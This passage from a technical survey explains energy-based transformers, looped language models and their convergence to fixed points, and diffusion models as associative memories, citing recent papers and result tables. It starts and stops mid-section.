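Some changes suggested by optimization theory did little for language modelling. Learned matrices that rescaled each step, to imitate Newton's method with less computation, helped only marginally. Their form also allows them to turn a downhill step into an uphill one. Xu and colleagues briefly tried a concave feedforward energy, which any plain gradient step would lower. Those models trained successfully but performed worse than models without this property. By contrast, adding a learned diagonal matrix to W_Qᵀ W_K, so that heads could also compare token vectors entry by entry,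 was essential for good performance.

### One energy for every step

The Energy Transformer (Benjamin Hoover, Dmitry Krotov and colleagues, 2023) applies one block repeatedly and assigns a single energy to the whole set of tokens. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (Bacvanski, You and colleagues, 2025) describes its attention term, which passes information between tokens, and its Hopfield term, which pulls each token towards learned patterns. The model can, for example, fill in the hidden patches of an image. The 2025 paper also gives conditions under which networks of this general kind must reach a stable fixed point when they run continuously in time: the connections must be equally strong in both directions, the units' responses must come from convex functions, and the energy must have a lower limit.

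Hu, Zou and Xu (2025), in *Hyperspherical Energy Transformer with Recurrent Depth*, built a related model called Hyper-SET. Its attention energy has the opposite sign to Hopfield's, so it pushes tokens apart instead of drawing them together. Its feedforward energy pulls them towards learned directions. Because every token appears in the energies of the others, the gradient has two attention terms, one for how a token attends to the others and one for how they attend to it.

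Hu and colleagues let the model learn its step sizes and did not force them to be positive, so nothing in the design guarantees descent. They measured the energy instead, and it fell on both Sudoku puzzles and small images. On Sudoku it kept falling when they ran the model for longer than in training. Both models in this table repeat a single layer:

| Task | Transformer | Hyper-SET | Wider Hyper-SET |
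|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku boards solved | 49.3% | 54.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10 images classified correctly | 84.6% | 84.6% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.4% | 54.2% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 57.8% | 54.8% | 56.0% |

For the image tasks, the transformer had 2.07 million weights and the two versions of Hyper-SET had 1.24 and 1.98 million. In restoring images with 40% of their content hidden, Hyper-SET had less than half as many weights as the transformer but did worse on every measure. It closed most of the gap with twice as many steps and a feedforward part eight times as wide, which made it nearly as large as the transformer.

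### Why language needs a different proof

These models let every token influence every other. This is a problem for a model that writes text from left to right, because if later words could change the vectors of earlier ones, the model would have access to the words it was supposed to predict. Language models therefore use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, or in some designs only to earlier ones. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) point out in *NRGPT* that simply adding this mask to the Energy Transformer breaks its guarantee. To lower the total energy, an earlier token would have to respond to the later tokens that attend to it, but the mask lets influence run only from earlier tokens to later ones, as in a Hopfield network with unequal weights.

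The solution gives each token its own energy, which depends only on that token and the earlier ones. It relies on a fact from the section on Hopfield's proof, that a network whose connections run only from earlier units to later ones can settle in order.

1. The first token depends on nothing else, so its energy falls at every update. Normalization gives the energy a lower limit, so the token eventually comes to rest.
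2. Once the first token has stopped, only the second token's own movement changes its energy. That energy now falls too, and the second token comes to rest.
3. The same argument applies to each later token in turn.

A token's energy can rise or fall until the earlier tokens have settled. The calculation also assumes very small updates and requires the matrix that multiplies each step to equal a positive constant times the normalization's scale factors. Dehmamy and colleagues note that models that meet the matrix condition don't necessarily perform best.

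In a test on nested arithmetic with 30 steps, the models that met the condition ended every run at a lower energy than they started with. The theorem doesn't cover a 100-step model with no restriction on the matrix, but that model also settled, and it solved every problem.

On ordinary text, Dehmamy and colleagues compared NRGPT with a standard GPT and with a transformer that applies one layer repeatedly. The loss is the average error in predicting the next token.

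| Model | Weights, equal width | Loss | Weights, similar size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT | 124 million | 2.92 | 124 million | 2.93 |
| Repeated layer | 85 million | 3.45 | 126 million | 3.08 |
| NRGPT | 90 million | 3.47 | 128 million | 3.30 |

At equal width, nearly all of the extra loss comes from repeating one layer rather than from the energy. At similar size, repetition adds 0.15 to the loss and the energy adds another 0.22. A loss of 2.93 corresponds to a typical probability of 5.3% for the correct next token, while a loss of 3.30 corresponds to 3.7%. NRGPT also requires up to twice as much computation per step as the repeated transformer.

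These text models ran for only 6 or 12 steps on passages of 1,024 tokens, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the earlier tokens will have settled by then. A designer could wait for each token to settle before starting the next. The energy would then reliably signal when to stop, but the model could no longer process all its tokens in parallel, which is one of the transformer's main advantages.

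The energy may have uses that don't require convergence. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) runs NRGPT for six steps and tests whether the energy partway through predicts people's reading times.

### Networks that score candidate answers

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, define one energy for the whole network instead of one for each layer. The network, built from ordinary transformer layers, takes a context and a candidate answer and outputs the energy, a single number that should be low when the two fit together. For text, the candidate is a set of probabilities for the next token. It starts as random noise, and each step changes it in the direction that lowers the energy.

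The training procedure runs several of these steps, compares the final candidate with the correct answer, and adjusts the network so that the descent ends closer to that answer. This requires differentiating through the whole descent, so training takes more computation than it does for an ordinary transformer. Poorly chosen step sizes often made training unstable.

The network and context stay fixed while the candidate changes, so there is a single energy to descend. But the energy has whatever shape the network learned, and steps of a preset size may overshoot. Gladstone and colleagues found that the energy did not settle for hard-to-predict tokens, such as "fox" in "the quick brown fox". They interpret this as a sign of uncertainty, which could be useful, but it means the descent fails to converge for some of the hardest predictions.

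Their main claim is that the loss fell up to 35% faster than a standard modern transformer's as data, model size and computation increased. This figure compares rates of improvement, not the losses themselves. In one comparison of models with identical training, the energy-based model had worse perplexity on its training task, 33.4 against 31.4, but did better on three of four other tests. The largest models had 800 million weights, so the prediction that the method would perform better at the scale of leading models is an extrapolation.

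Gladstone and colleagues also report that extra computation per token improved perplexity by up to 29%. The ordinary transformer could not gain in this way because it makes a single pass for each token. Larger language models usually use extra computation by writing out intermediate steps, but the models in this experiment were too small to benefit from that.

The method struggles when many different answers are acceptable, as in generating images of a given class. Gladstone and colleagues suspect this happens because training favours an energy with a single valley around the correct answer.

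### Low energy and right answers

Some developers present energy-based models as more trustworthy than language models. Logical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, announced its model Kona 1.0 in January 2026. The product page, *Kona 1.0*, has the slogan "Certainty, Not Probability" and describes the model as enforcing constraints instead of predicting likely outcomes.

A low energy doesn't guarantee a correct answer, even when the energy is exactly what its designers intended. One of Bacvanski and colleagues' circuits stores the 16 valid words of a Hamming code, seven-bit strings chosen so that a receiver can correct any single wrong bit. If one bit is wrong, the network can settle at the original word. If two are wrong, a different valid word is closer, and at high β the network settles there. All 16 words have the same energy, so the energy doesn't show whether the network reached the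 right one.

When a network learns its energy from data, the score can also be wrong. In the eight-unit Hopfield network, the majority vote had a lower energy than any of the stored patterns. Hyper-SET's energy fell on Sudoku, but the model left 45% of the boards unsolved. Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) is more cautious than the company's slogan. It describes the energy as a learned score and low energy as "more consistent with constraints / objectives".

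A learned energy can still be useful for ranking answers. When Gladstone and colleagues generated several candidates and kept the one with the lowest energy, predictions improved, and the improvement grew with more training. To know how far to trust the ranking, a user would also need to know how often low-energy answers are wrong.

The company's public test doesn't provide that number. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that Kona solved 96.2% of hard Sudoku puzzles, in about a third of a second on average, while a group of language models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2%. Kona solved nearly 13,000 puzzles, so it must have failed on roughly 500. The report doesn't state whether those runs stopped at a high energy, which would have warned the user, or at a low one.

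The comparison also favours Kona because it had learned the structure of Sudoku, while the language models had no special training and could not run code. Logical Intelligence turned off code execution because the models could otherwise have written a program to search for the solution, which it regarded as a test of coding, not reasoning. Such a program would still be useful to someone who needs a correct answer, though, because it can check every row, column and box exactly, which a learned energy doesn't do.

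Logical Intelligence's strongest result on verified reasoning comes from a separate system, Aleph, which coordinates Kona, language models and other tools. The company reports a near-perfect score for Aleph on PutnamBench, a set of hard mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check formally. The assurance that a proof is correct comes from the proof checker, which applies the same rules whatever kind of model wrote the proof.

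## Language models that repeat their layers until they settle

A repeated computation is guaranteed to settle if an energy falls at every step. It also settles if it is a contraction, meaning that every pass shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some fixed factor. A contraction needs neither symmetric weights nor an energy function, and all the values can change at once. But it has only one end state, so it can't serve as a memory for several patterns. Language models that repeat the same layers can avoid this problem by making each pass depend on the input as well as the current state, so that each input has its own end state.

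### One fixed point for every start

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the rule x ← ax + b with a = 0.5 and b = 1, which has its fixed point at 2. Each pass halves the distance to 2, so a run from 10 goes to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and a run from −6 goes to −2, 0, 1 and 1.5. With a = 1.1 and the same b, the rule also has exactly one fixed point, −10, but each pass increases the distance from it by 10%. A run that starts at −9 is more than 100 away from −10 after 50 passes.

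Stefan Banach proved the general result in 1922. It applies when a pass multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L, where L is below 1.

1. Each step of a run is at most L times as long as the step before it.
2. All the remaining steps together are therefore at most L/(1 − L) times as long as the last one, so the state closes in on a limit.
3. The limit is a fixed point, because a contraction is continuous.
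4. There can't be two fixed points. A pass would leave both in place, and the distance between them would not shrink.

The bound in step 2 also shows when it is safe to stop. If the last step had length 0.01 and L is 0.5, the fixed point is at most 0.01 away. If L is 0.99, it may be as far as 0.99 away. Without a bound on L, small steps don't show that the run is near a fixed point. For example, a run whose steps have lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on can travel any distance even though its steps keep shrinking.

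A fixed point can exist without being reachable, as the case a = 1.1 shows. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) contrasts Banach's theorem with Brouwer's, which guarantees a fixed point for any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region into itself. There may be several fixed points, though, and repeating the map may not lead towards any of them. For example, if a disc is repeatedly turned by 90 degrees, its centre stays in place while every other point keeps circling it.

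### The spectral radius

It is hard to prove that a trained network is a contraction everywhere, so researchers usually examine it near one state. The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each number in the next state responds to a small change in each number in the current one. Near a fixed point, each pass multiplies a small displacement by this table. The table's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is the long-run growth factor per pass of a typical displacement. If it is below 1, nearby states return to the fixed point. For the rule x ← ax + b, the spectral radius is the absolute value of a.

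This test is only local. The two-pattern attention memory from earlier, x ← tanh(2x), has fixed points near 0.957 and −0.957, each with a spectral radius of about 0.17. Both easily pass the test, but the starting point still determines where a run ends.

Li (2026) points out in *Quantizing Looped Transformers* that displacements can also grow at first when the spectral radius is below 1. Suppose a pass takes (x, y) to (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y). The spectral radius is 0.5, but one pass turns a displacement of (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), and later passes shrink it toward zero.

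### Networks that solve for their end state

In 2019 Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced deep equilibrium models, which replace a stack of layers with a single repeated block. The model uses a numerical solver to find the block's fixed point, rather than running the block a preset number of times, and takes that point as its output. Training requires calculating how the fixed point moves when the weights change. This can be calculated from the fixed point alone, so the computer doesn't have to store the steps that led to it. The original design did not guarantee that a fixed point existed or that there was only one.

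Ezra Winston and Zico Kolter provided that guarantee in 2020 with monotone networks. They constructed the weights so that, throughout training, every eigenvalue of the average of the weight matrix and its transpose is less than 1. With common response functions, the network then has exactly one fixed point for each input.

Monotone networks need not be contractions. The condition on their weights guarantees a unique fixed point, but repeating the layer may not reach it without a suitable solver, which guarantees convergence. For example, the rule x ← max(0, b − 3x) meets the condition because its weight, −3, is below 1. With b = 4, its only fixed point is 1, but a run from 0 alternates between 0 and 4 forever. If each pass moves x only a quarter of the way to its new value, the run from 0 reaches 1 in one step.

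### Four language models over 128 passes

A looped language model applies the same block of layers several times before each output. Most designs also have ordinary layers before and after the block. The state is a list of vectors, one for each token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four such models for 128 passes on 256 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K test set. They treated the state after pass 128 as an approximate fixed point and measured how far the earlier states were from it.

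| Model | Layers in the block | Typical passes in training | Input fed back in at each pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125, 3.5 billion weights | 4 | 32 | Yes | Approaches a fixed point |
| Retrofitted Llama, 1 billion | 6 | 32 | Yes | Approaches a fixed point |
| Parcae, 770 million | 6 | 8 | Yes | Approaches a fixed point |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion | 24 | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |

The retrofitted model is an ordinary Llama that its developers later trained to repeat its middle layers. In the three models that settle, each layer approaches its own end state, so the vectors end up following the same path through the block on every pass. Ouro's steps also become small, but its state keeps moving away from where it was, as in the run with steps of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

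Blayney and colleagues explain part of the difference by writing a pass as

s ← As + Be + R(s, e),

where e is the encoded input, A is the matrix that carries the old state over, and R contains everything nonlinear. They measured the spectral radius of A as 0.24 for Huginn, 0.48 for the retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 for two other retrofitted models. These figures describe the carry-over matrix, not the whole pass. For example, the rule x ← 0.5x + tanh(x) has a carry-over factor of 0.5, but near zero its total slope is 1.5 and the state moves away. The formula also doesn't strictly apply to Huginn, which rescales its state inside the block.

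Li measured the full Jacobian of a pass in Huginn after 32 passes on each of 30 prompts. Its spectral radius averaged 1.064 and exceeded 1 on nine prompts. At those states, small displacements in at least one direction would tend to grow. One token is enough to cause this, because tokens can influence only later ones, which makes the radius for a prompt the largest radius that any of its tokens has by itself.

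Random disturbances nevertheless shrink in Huginn. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, added noise equal to 10% of the state's size and found that each later pass reduced the noise to 0.892 of its previous size, which would leave about 16% of it after 16 passes. The noise grew in every other model they tested, including two ordinary transformers, where they tracked it from layer to layer. They don't know why Huginn differs. The two results are compatible because random noise in thousands of dimensions has only a small component along any single direction, and a weakly expanding direction can take many passes to have a noticeable effect.

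### Why feeding the input back in matters

Repeating the rule x ← 0.5x + b brings x to 2b, whatever value x starts from. If b is the input, each input has its own answer. If b is a constant and the input is only the starting value of x, every input gives the same answer.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) extends this point to networks that aren't contractions. If a smooth network receives its input only as a starting state, then for almost all settings of the weights its fixed points are isolated and countable. If normalization also confines the states to a bounded region, there are only finitely many. The input can then affect the final answer only by determining which basin the network starts in, as in a Hopfield network.

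Such a selection is difficult to learn. If the spectral radius at a fixed point is below 1, the effect of a small change in the input shrinks exponentially with each pass, so training provides almost no signal about it. If the radius is above 1, runs don't normally reach the fixed point. At exactly 1, convergence is very slow. Labovich also trained small looped transformers to compute running sums of 32 bits and tested them on 512 bits. When the models didn't receive the input at each pass, they scored 0% in every configuration.

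Blayney and colleagues tested 12-layer models with random weights to separate the effect of architecture from that of learning. Every configuration was unstable unless the input was supplied at each pass. Most were stable when it was, but a model with Ouro's arrangement of normalization was not. One unstable design looked stable when the researchers compared only the directions of its states, because its vectors were growing so large that each new contribution barely changed their direction.

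They also trained small Parcae models with at most 16 passes, replacing the matrix A with a single number. When that number was 0.25, the models kept predicting text as accurately well beyond 16 passes. When it was 1.0, the states kept growing and predictions got worse. Because the researchers changed little else, this is better evidence for the effect of the carry-over than comparing Huginn with Ouro, which differ in many ways.

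The input also affects what the state contains. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that a concept Huginn has computed by its second or third pass stays readable through the end of the 16-pass test. It attributes this to the input rather than to the state carried over between passes. Ouro loses such concepts at the end of each pass and computes them again in the next.

Training can matter as much as architecture. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained models of Huginn's design with exactly five passes. Running the models for 64 passes raised their perplexity by more than 25% if training had traced errors back through all five passes to adjust the weights, but by at most 2% if it had traced them back through only the last two.

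### Orbits and drifts

Jonas Geiping and colleagues, who built Huginn, reported in 2025 that the states of some tokens never settle. Some circle in what they called orbits, and others drift steadily in one direction. Circling can arise when the Jacobian has a pair of complex eigenvalues, which rotate a displacement from the fixed point as well as scaling it. If the displacement grows slightly near the fixed point and the network's nonlinearity limits its growth further out, the state keeps circling.

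Blayney and colleagues searched the GSM8K test set for such tokens. In Huginn, they made up about 0.02% of all tokens. Geiping and colleagues had plotted orbits using a long system prompt that describes an assistant's personality, and with that prompt the share rose to 0.14%. Replacing the prompt with padding of the same length gave 0.05%, so length alone does not explain the increase. The retrofitted Llama had almost none under any prompt.

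These shares depend on a loose definition of settling. The search counted a token as settled if, in at least 90% of passes, its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with its final vector. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity can still differ by nearly a third of their length. Small orbits would therefore count as fixed points, and they may be one reason Li found radii above 1 on so many prompts. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages vary with them, but orbits and drifts were rare at every setting they tried.

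It is also unclear whether the motion is useful. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that an orbit could be part of the computation or a leftover oscillation that delays settling.

### Settling on a wrong answer

More passes should give a looped model more time to work on a problem, but they can also make a good answer worse. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K after eight passes was 20.47 percentage points below its peak. After Ouro was fine-tuned with a random number of passes and a penalty intended to reduce the spectral radius, the drop was 8.26 points from a higher peak.

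| Version of Ouro 1.4B | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9% | 75.2% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 80.1% | 60.1% |
| Random passes and penalty | 75.9% | 82.0% | 74.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data raised the score at four passes but barely improved it at eight, so the extra training data doesn't explain the improvement. Tests with only one of the two changes indicated that both contributed. Together they roughly doubled the compute needed for training.

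It is less certain that the spectral radius itself improved. Computing it exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so the penalty in the published algorithm uses a single step that measures how much one pass stretches a random direction. Averaged over directions, this measurement depends on the sum of the squares of all the Jacobian's entries, while the spectral radius depends on its largest eigenvalue. The algorithm also takes the measurement at whatever state the model has reached, which may not be a fixed point. The remaining loss of accuracy shows that the new model still doesn't stay at its best answers.

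Yang and colleagues studied the underlying problem in one-layer models that they trained to add four-digit numbers in four passes. The results depended mainly on where the models applied normalization. Models that normalized only the input to each sublayer stayed accurate for some time beyond four passes, but their states kept growing and accuracy eventually collapsed. In models that normalized the whole state after adding each sublayer's output, the states stayed bounded and approached attractors. These models were stable in the sense of the convergence theorems, but their attractors gave wrong answers.

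With random passes and the penalty, a bounded model solved every test problem at every number of passes tried, without receiving the input at each pass. This is consistent with Labovich's theorem, because a finite set of fixed points can be enough for the fewer than 20,000 possible sums. Too strong a penalty made addition harder to learn and significantly reduced accuracy.

Some looped models can settle on either a correct or an incorrect answer to the same problem. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examines the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a looped network for puzzles. The model has several fixed points, some of which are false solutions, and it tends to stay at the first one it reaches, usually the one closest to its start. These false solutions resemble the spurious states of a Hopfield network, and convergence alone doesn't distinguish them from the correct solution.

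### Tokens that settle at different times

Huang and colleagues counted a token in Huginn as settled once its vector changed by less than 2% at every later pass they observed. Tokens in the same text took very different numbers of passes to settle. This number correlated only weakly with a token's position (0.14), and later tokens often settled before earlier ones. In the proof for the energy-based model NRGPT, by contrast, tokens stop changing in the order they appear in the text. Both can be true, because a token that attends only weakly to an unsettled neighbour can almost stop changing before that neighbour does.

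*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) measured how predictions, rather than vectors, changed from pass to pass in a model with 57 million weights. The median token's prediction had stopped changing noticeably by the sixth pass. About 10% of predictions were still changing at the eighth pass and 0.1% at the sixteenth. The model had been trained with an average of eight passes. Spaces settled earliest and content words latest.

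This suggests that a model could save computation by stopping work on each token when its prediction stops changing. In Logan's test, this rule used an average of 4.94 passes per token and matched the quality of using eight for every token. A small classifier that Logan trained to predict when to stop needed 7.99. Logan's program still computed the passes it ignored, so the test itself saved no computation. The result also comes from one training run of one small model.

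Settling can also save memory. A language model stores keys and values for every token so that later tokens can attend to them, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for each pass. If a token's state has settled, the last set can replace the others. Huang and colleagues report that doing this hardly changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but makes Ouro's collapse, as one would expect if only Huginn's states settle.

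### Proofs with conditions and measurements with limits

The convergence proofs for looped language models are correct but conditional. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) multiplies the state by a fixed factor before passing it to the layers. Each pass is a contraction if this factor, times the most that the layers can stretch the difference between two states, is below 1. With a factor of 0.1, the layers would have to stretch differences less than tenfold. The trained weights have to meet this condition, and the architecture doesn't ensure that they do.

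*Solve the Loop* (2026) proves that if a looped model's block is a contraction with factor L < 1 in a region around a fixed point, and the run starts in that region, then after T passes the model's distance from the fixed point is at most L^T times its starting distance. The paper adds that a trained transformer block may not satisfy this assumption. Huang and colleagues also assume contraction when they prove that replacing the stored keys and values leads to the same end state. Blayney and colleagues prove, without assuming contraction, that if the whole block has reached a fixed point, every layer in it has too, but this doesn't establish that the block will reach one.

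The evidence that Huginn's runs settle therefore consists of measurements on particular texts. Huginn starts each run from random numbers, and Li found that two runs with different random starts made the same prediction for 98.9% of tokens. The start hardly matters for these prompts, as we would expect from a contraction, which has only one end state. However, different states can produce the same prediction, and agreement on 50 prompts can't rule out a second attractor that other starts or texts would reach. A run of 128 passes also can't rule out a drift too slow to notice in that time.

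The results for one network may not hold for another of the same design. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) found that networks with the same architecture can develop different dynamics depending on their random initial weights.

Even a small change to a trained model can affect how it settles. Li rounded Huginn's weights to four bits, a common way to save memory. With coarse rounding of only the layer that combines the state with the input, the spectral radius rose above 1 on all 30 prompts, and the model's predictions matched the original's for only 10.5% of tokens. When the same layer of the retrofitted Llama was rounded in the same way, the state instead moved away from the original end state for about four passes and then stayed at a nearly constant distance, as if it had reached a new fixed point. With coarse rounding, the retrofitted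 Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 0%.

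## Diffusion models and autoencoders: training examples as attractors

The end states of a looped language model are by-products of training that nobody chooses. In some other networks, training turns the examples themselves into attractors, without any formula for storing them. Autoencoders are the simplest case. Diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, are more complicated, because one that stored its examples perfectly would be useless for generating new images.

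### Autoencoders that return their training images

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) gave autoencoders far more weights than they needed to copy their training images perfectly, then repeatedly fed each output back in as the next input.

A network can reproduce its training examples exactly without storing them as attractors. Suppose the training examples are the numbers 1 and −1. The rules x ← x, x ← x³ and x ← (3x − x³)/2 all have both examples as fixed points, so all three have zero training error. When each rule is applied repeatedly from 0.5, the first stays at 0.5. The second goes to 0.125 and then 0.002, away from both examples. The third goes to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98, approaching the nearer example. Only the third rule makes the examples attractors,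 because its slope at both is 0. For images, the equivalent test is whether the spectral radius of the network's Jacobian is below 1 at each training image.

In their main experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network with 10 layers of 1,024 units on 500 small photographs, until the error was below 10^−8. All 500 photographs passed the test. When the network started from a damaged photograph, it often recovered the original, far more often than chance even when half of the image was corrupted. Some damaged photographs led to a different training image. The researchers also started the network from 40,000 unseen photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no attractors other than the training images. Some of their other autoencoders did have spurious attractors.

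Storage depended strongly on the size of the network. With 512 units per layer and 100 images of handwritten digits, a network of depth 1 stored none of the images, while networks of depth 11, 21 and 31 stored 24, 75 and 99. A network with one hidden layer stored all 100 as a single cycle when it was trained to map each image to the next in a list, and the last back to the first. The same method stored 389 frames of the film *Steamboat Willie*. Cycles are easier to store because disturbances only have to shrink over a full round, so they can grow at some steps if they shrink enough at others.

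The proof covers much less than the experiments. It applies only to a single training example and specially chosen starting weights, which make it possible to calculate the result of training exactly. In a network with two hidden units, the spectral radius at the example is 0.263. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proved that infinitely many other weight settings would reproduce the example perfectly without making it an attractor, so whether it becomes one depends on which perfect solution gradient descent finds.

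*Randomly initialized autoencoders* (2026) proves that a sufficiently deep autoencoder with small enough random weights almost certainly has only one stable fixed point, at zero, and converges to it from every starting point. Attractors at the training images must therefore develop during training. For extremely wide networks, *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020) finds that whether several examples become attractors depends on the size of the input vectors, so the proof for one example does not explain the general case.

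Ordinary autoencoders, which compress their input through a narrow middle layer, also have attractors. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) trained 30 of them with middle layers of between 2 and 512 numbers and repeated the loop in the compressed representation. With 16 numbers or fewer, the attractors resembled particular training images and the networks reproduced new images badly. With wider middle layers, the attractors resembled training images less and the networks reproduced new images better. This is compatible with the earlier finding that bigger networks store more, because a narrow layer restricts how many directions the output can vary in, whereas Radhakrishnan's networks had more capacity than they needed. Resemblance was measured by cosine similarity, which can be high even for images that are not copies.

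Fumero and colleagues then examined the autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a very large dataset. Starting from random noise, they found 4,096 attractors and combined them to rebuild images from six datasets, including satellite and medical images. These reconstructions had lower errors than ones built from the same number of random vectors. Attractors in a large network can therefore represent features that many images share.

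### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a training image and choose a noise level, anywhere from very low to so high that the image is unrecognisable.
2. Add random Gaussian noise of that strength to every pixel.
3. Give the network the noisy image and the noise level, and ask it to estimate the noise. Subtracting the estimate gives a guess at the clean image.
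4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error.

To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the image, and the program removes part of that estimate and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, which leaves the noise level slightly lower. The program repeats this for a preset number of steps.

Denoising in a diffusion model resembles recall in a Hopfield network, where a damaged pattern moves towards a stored one. *Memory in Plain Sight* (2023) lists some differences. A diffusion model runs for a fixed time, whereas an associative memory can run indefinitely. Its network also outputs a direction of movement rather than an energy, and the learned directions need not be the slope of any energy function.

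### The energy of a perfect denoiser

If the network learned its task perfectly, however, an energy would exist, and we can calculate it. Let ξ^1 to ξ^p be the training images, s the noisy image, and 1/β the variance of the noise.

1. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the training images, weighted by how likely each is to have produced s.
2. Because the noise is Gaussian, the weight a_μ of image ξ^μ is proportional to e^(−β|s − ξ^μ|²/2).
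3. The best correction to s is therefore Σ_μ a_μ ξ^μ − s.
4. Now define the energy E(s) = −(1/β) ln Σ_μ e^(−β|s − ξ^μ|²/2). Differentiating it gives a slope of s − Σ_μ a_μ ξ^μ, so the best correction points exactly downhill.
5. Expand the square as |s|² − 2ξ^μ·s + |ξ^μ|². If all the images have the same length, the last term is a constant, and

E(s) = −(1/β) ln Σ_μ e^(βξ^μ·s) + ½|s|² + constant.

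This is the energy of the dense associative memory whose update matches attention. *In search of dispersed memories* (Ambrogioni, 2023) derives the equivalence and shows that, as the noise approaches zero, it also holds for images of different lengths and for most noise processes in use.

The inverse temperature β is fixed in a Hopfield network, but in a diffusion model it rises during generation as the noise falls. In the two-pattern example from the section on attention, a single run would start with one valley and end with two, one at each pattern. Generation is therefore similar to simulated annealing. The random part of each step also shrinks to zero, so the run ends at a training example.

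With exact corrections and fine enough steps, a perfectly trained diffusion model would produce one of its training examples, each with equal probability. Real networks can come close to this. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) proves that a two-layer denoising network with at least as many hidden units as examples can store the examples in its weights. When such a network was trained on five photographs of faces, the faces were visible in the columns of its weight matrix.

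### From copies to new images

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, studied what happens between storing every example and producing new images. For each of four image datasets, they trained diffusion models on 38 training sets of different sizes, from two images up to the full dataset. Each model then generated four times as many images as it had trained on. They sorted the results into three groups:

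- **Memorised:** very close to a training image.
- **Spurious:** not close to any training image, but very close to another generated image.
- **Generalised:** not close to either.

The second group corresponds to the spurious states in Hopfield's 1982 network. If a model keeps producing the same image from different noise, that image probably has its own basin of attraction. One model trained on pictures of clothing repeatedly generated a shirt with one sleeve, although the shirts in its training set had two sleeves or none.

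As the training sets grew, the share of memorised images fell and the share of generalised ones rose. Spurious images were most common around the transition. Pham's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, extends this work and puts the peak at about 4,900 training images for churches and 7,700 for clothing, and slightly below 21,400 for handwritten digits. Larger networks made the transition at larger training set sizes because they could memorise more. Pham also reports that generating eight images per training image, instead of four, revealed more spurious images near the peak. The measured share of spurious images therefore depends partly on how many images are generated, but it still rose and then fell as the training set grew.

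Pham and colleagues showed this change in the landscape in a simpler experiment, training models on points from a circle. With two points, the energy had a minimum at each. With nine, some minima appeared away from the training points. With 1,000, the low-energy states formed a nearly continuous valley around the circle. In the limit of infinite data and low noise, the exact energy is approximately (R − 1)², where R is the distance from the centre and the circle has radius 1. Every point on the circle then has the same minimum energy. A generalising model of this kind doesn't have a separate basin for each image it can produce.

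On the image datasets, too, memorised images had the largest basins on average, followed by spurious and then generalised ones. On small colour photographs, the spurious images had the lowest energy of the three groups during the transition, like the majority vote that displaced three stored patterns in the eight-unit Hopfield network. The evidence from Stable Diffusion is weaker because Pham and colleagues picked a few examples by hand. The curvature of the energy around those examples followed the expected order.

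The Hopfield analogy only partly explains these spurious images. In the exact energy, nearby examples can merge into a new minimum with some noise, but each regains its own minimum as the noise goes to zero. So a finished image can be spurious only if the network failed to reach the exact optimum, because of limited capacity or training. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a network able to learn the exact optimum, and they treat the theory's success in practical networks as an empirical finding.

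Text diffusion models show a similar transition. In Pham's thesis, models with 24 to 384 million weights restored sentences in which some words had been replaced at random. Models trained on little text restored their training sentences perfectly and failed on unseen ones. With more text, the recovery rates for training and unseen sentences moved closer until they were equal.

Another test feeds a diffusion model's output back into it, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did with autoencoders. In *Anchored or Drifting*, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026) repeatedly added a little noise to an image and had a small model remove it, using models trained on between 100 and 10,000 photographs. After 40 rounds, unseen images had moved one and a half to two times as far as training images, and more than 90% of them were closer to the training set than when they started. This was true at every size of training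 set, so the pull towards the training data remained even where memorisation was much weaker.

### Two training times

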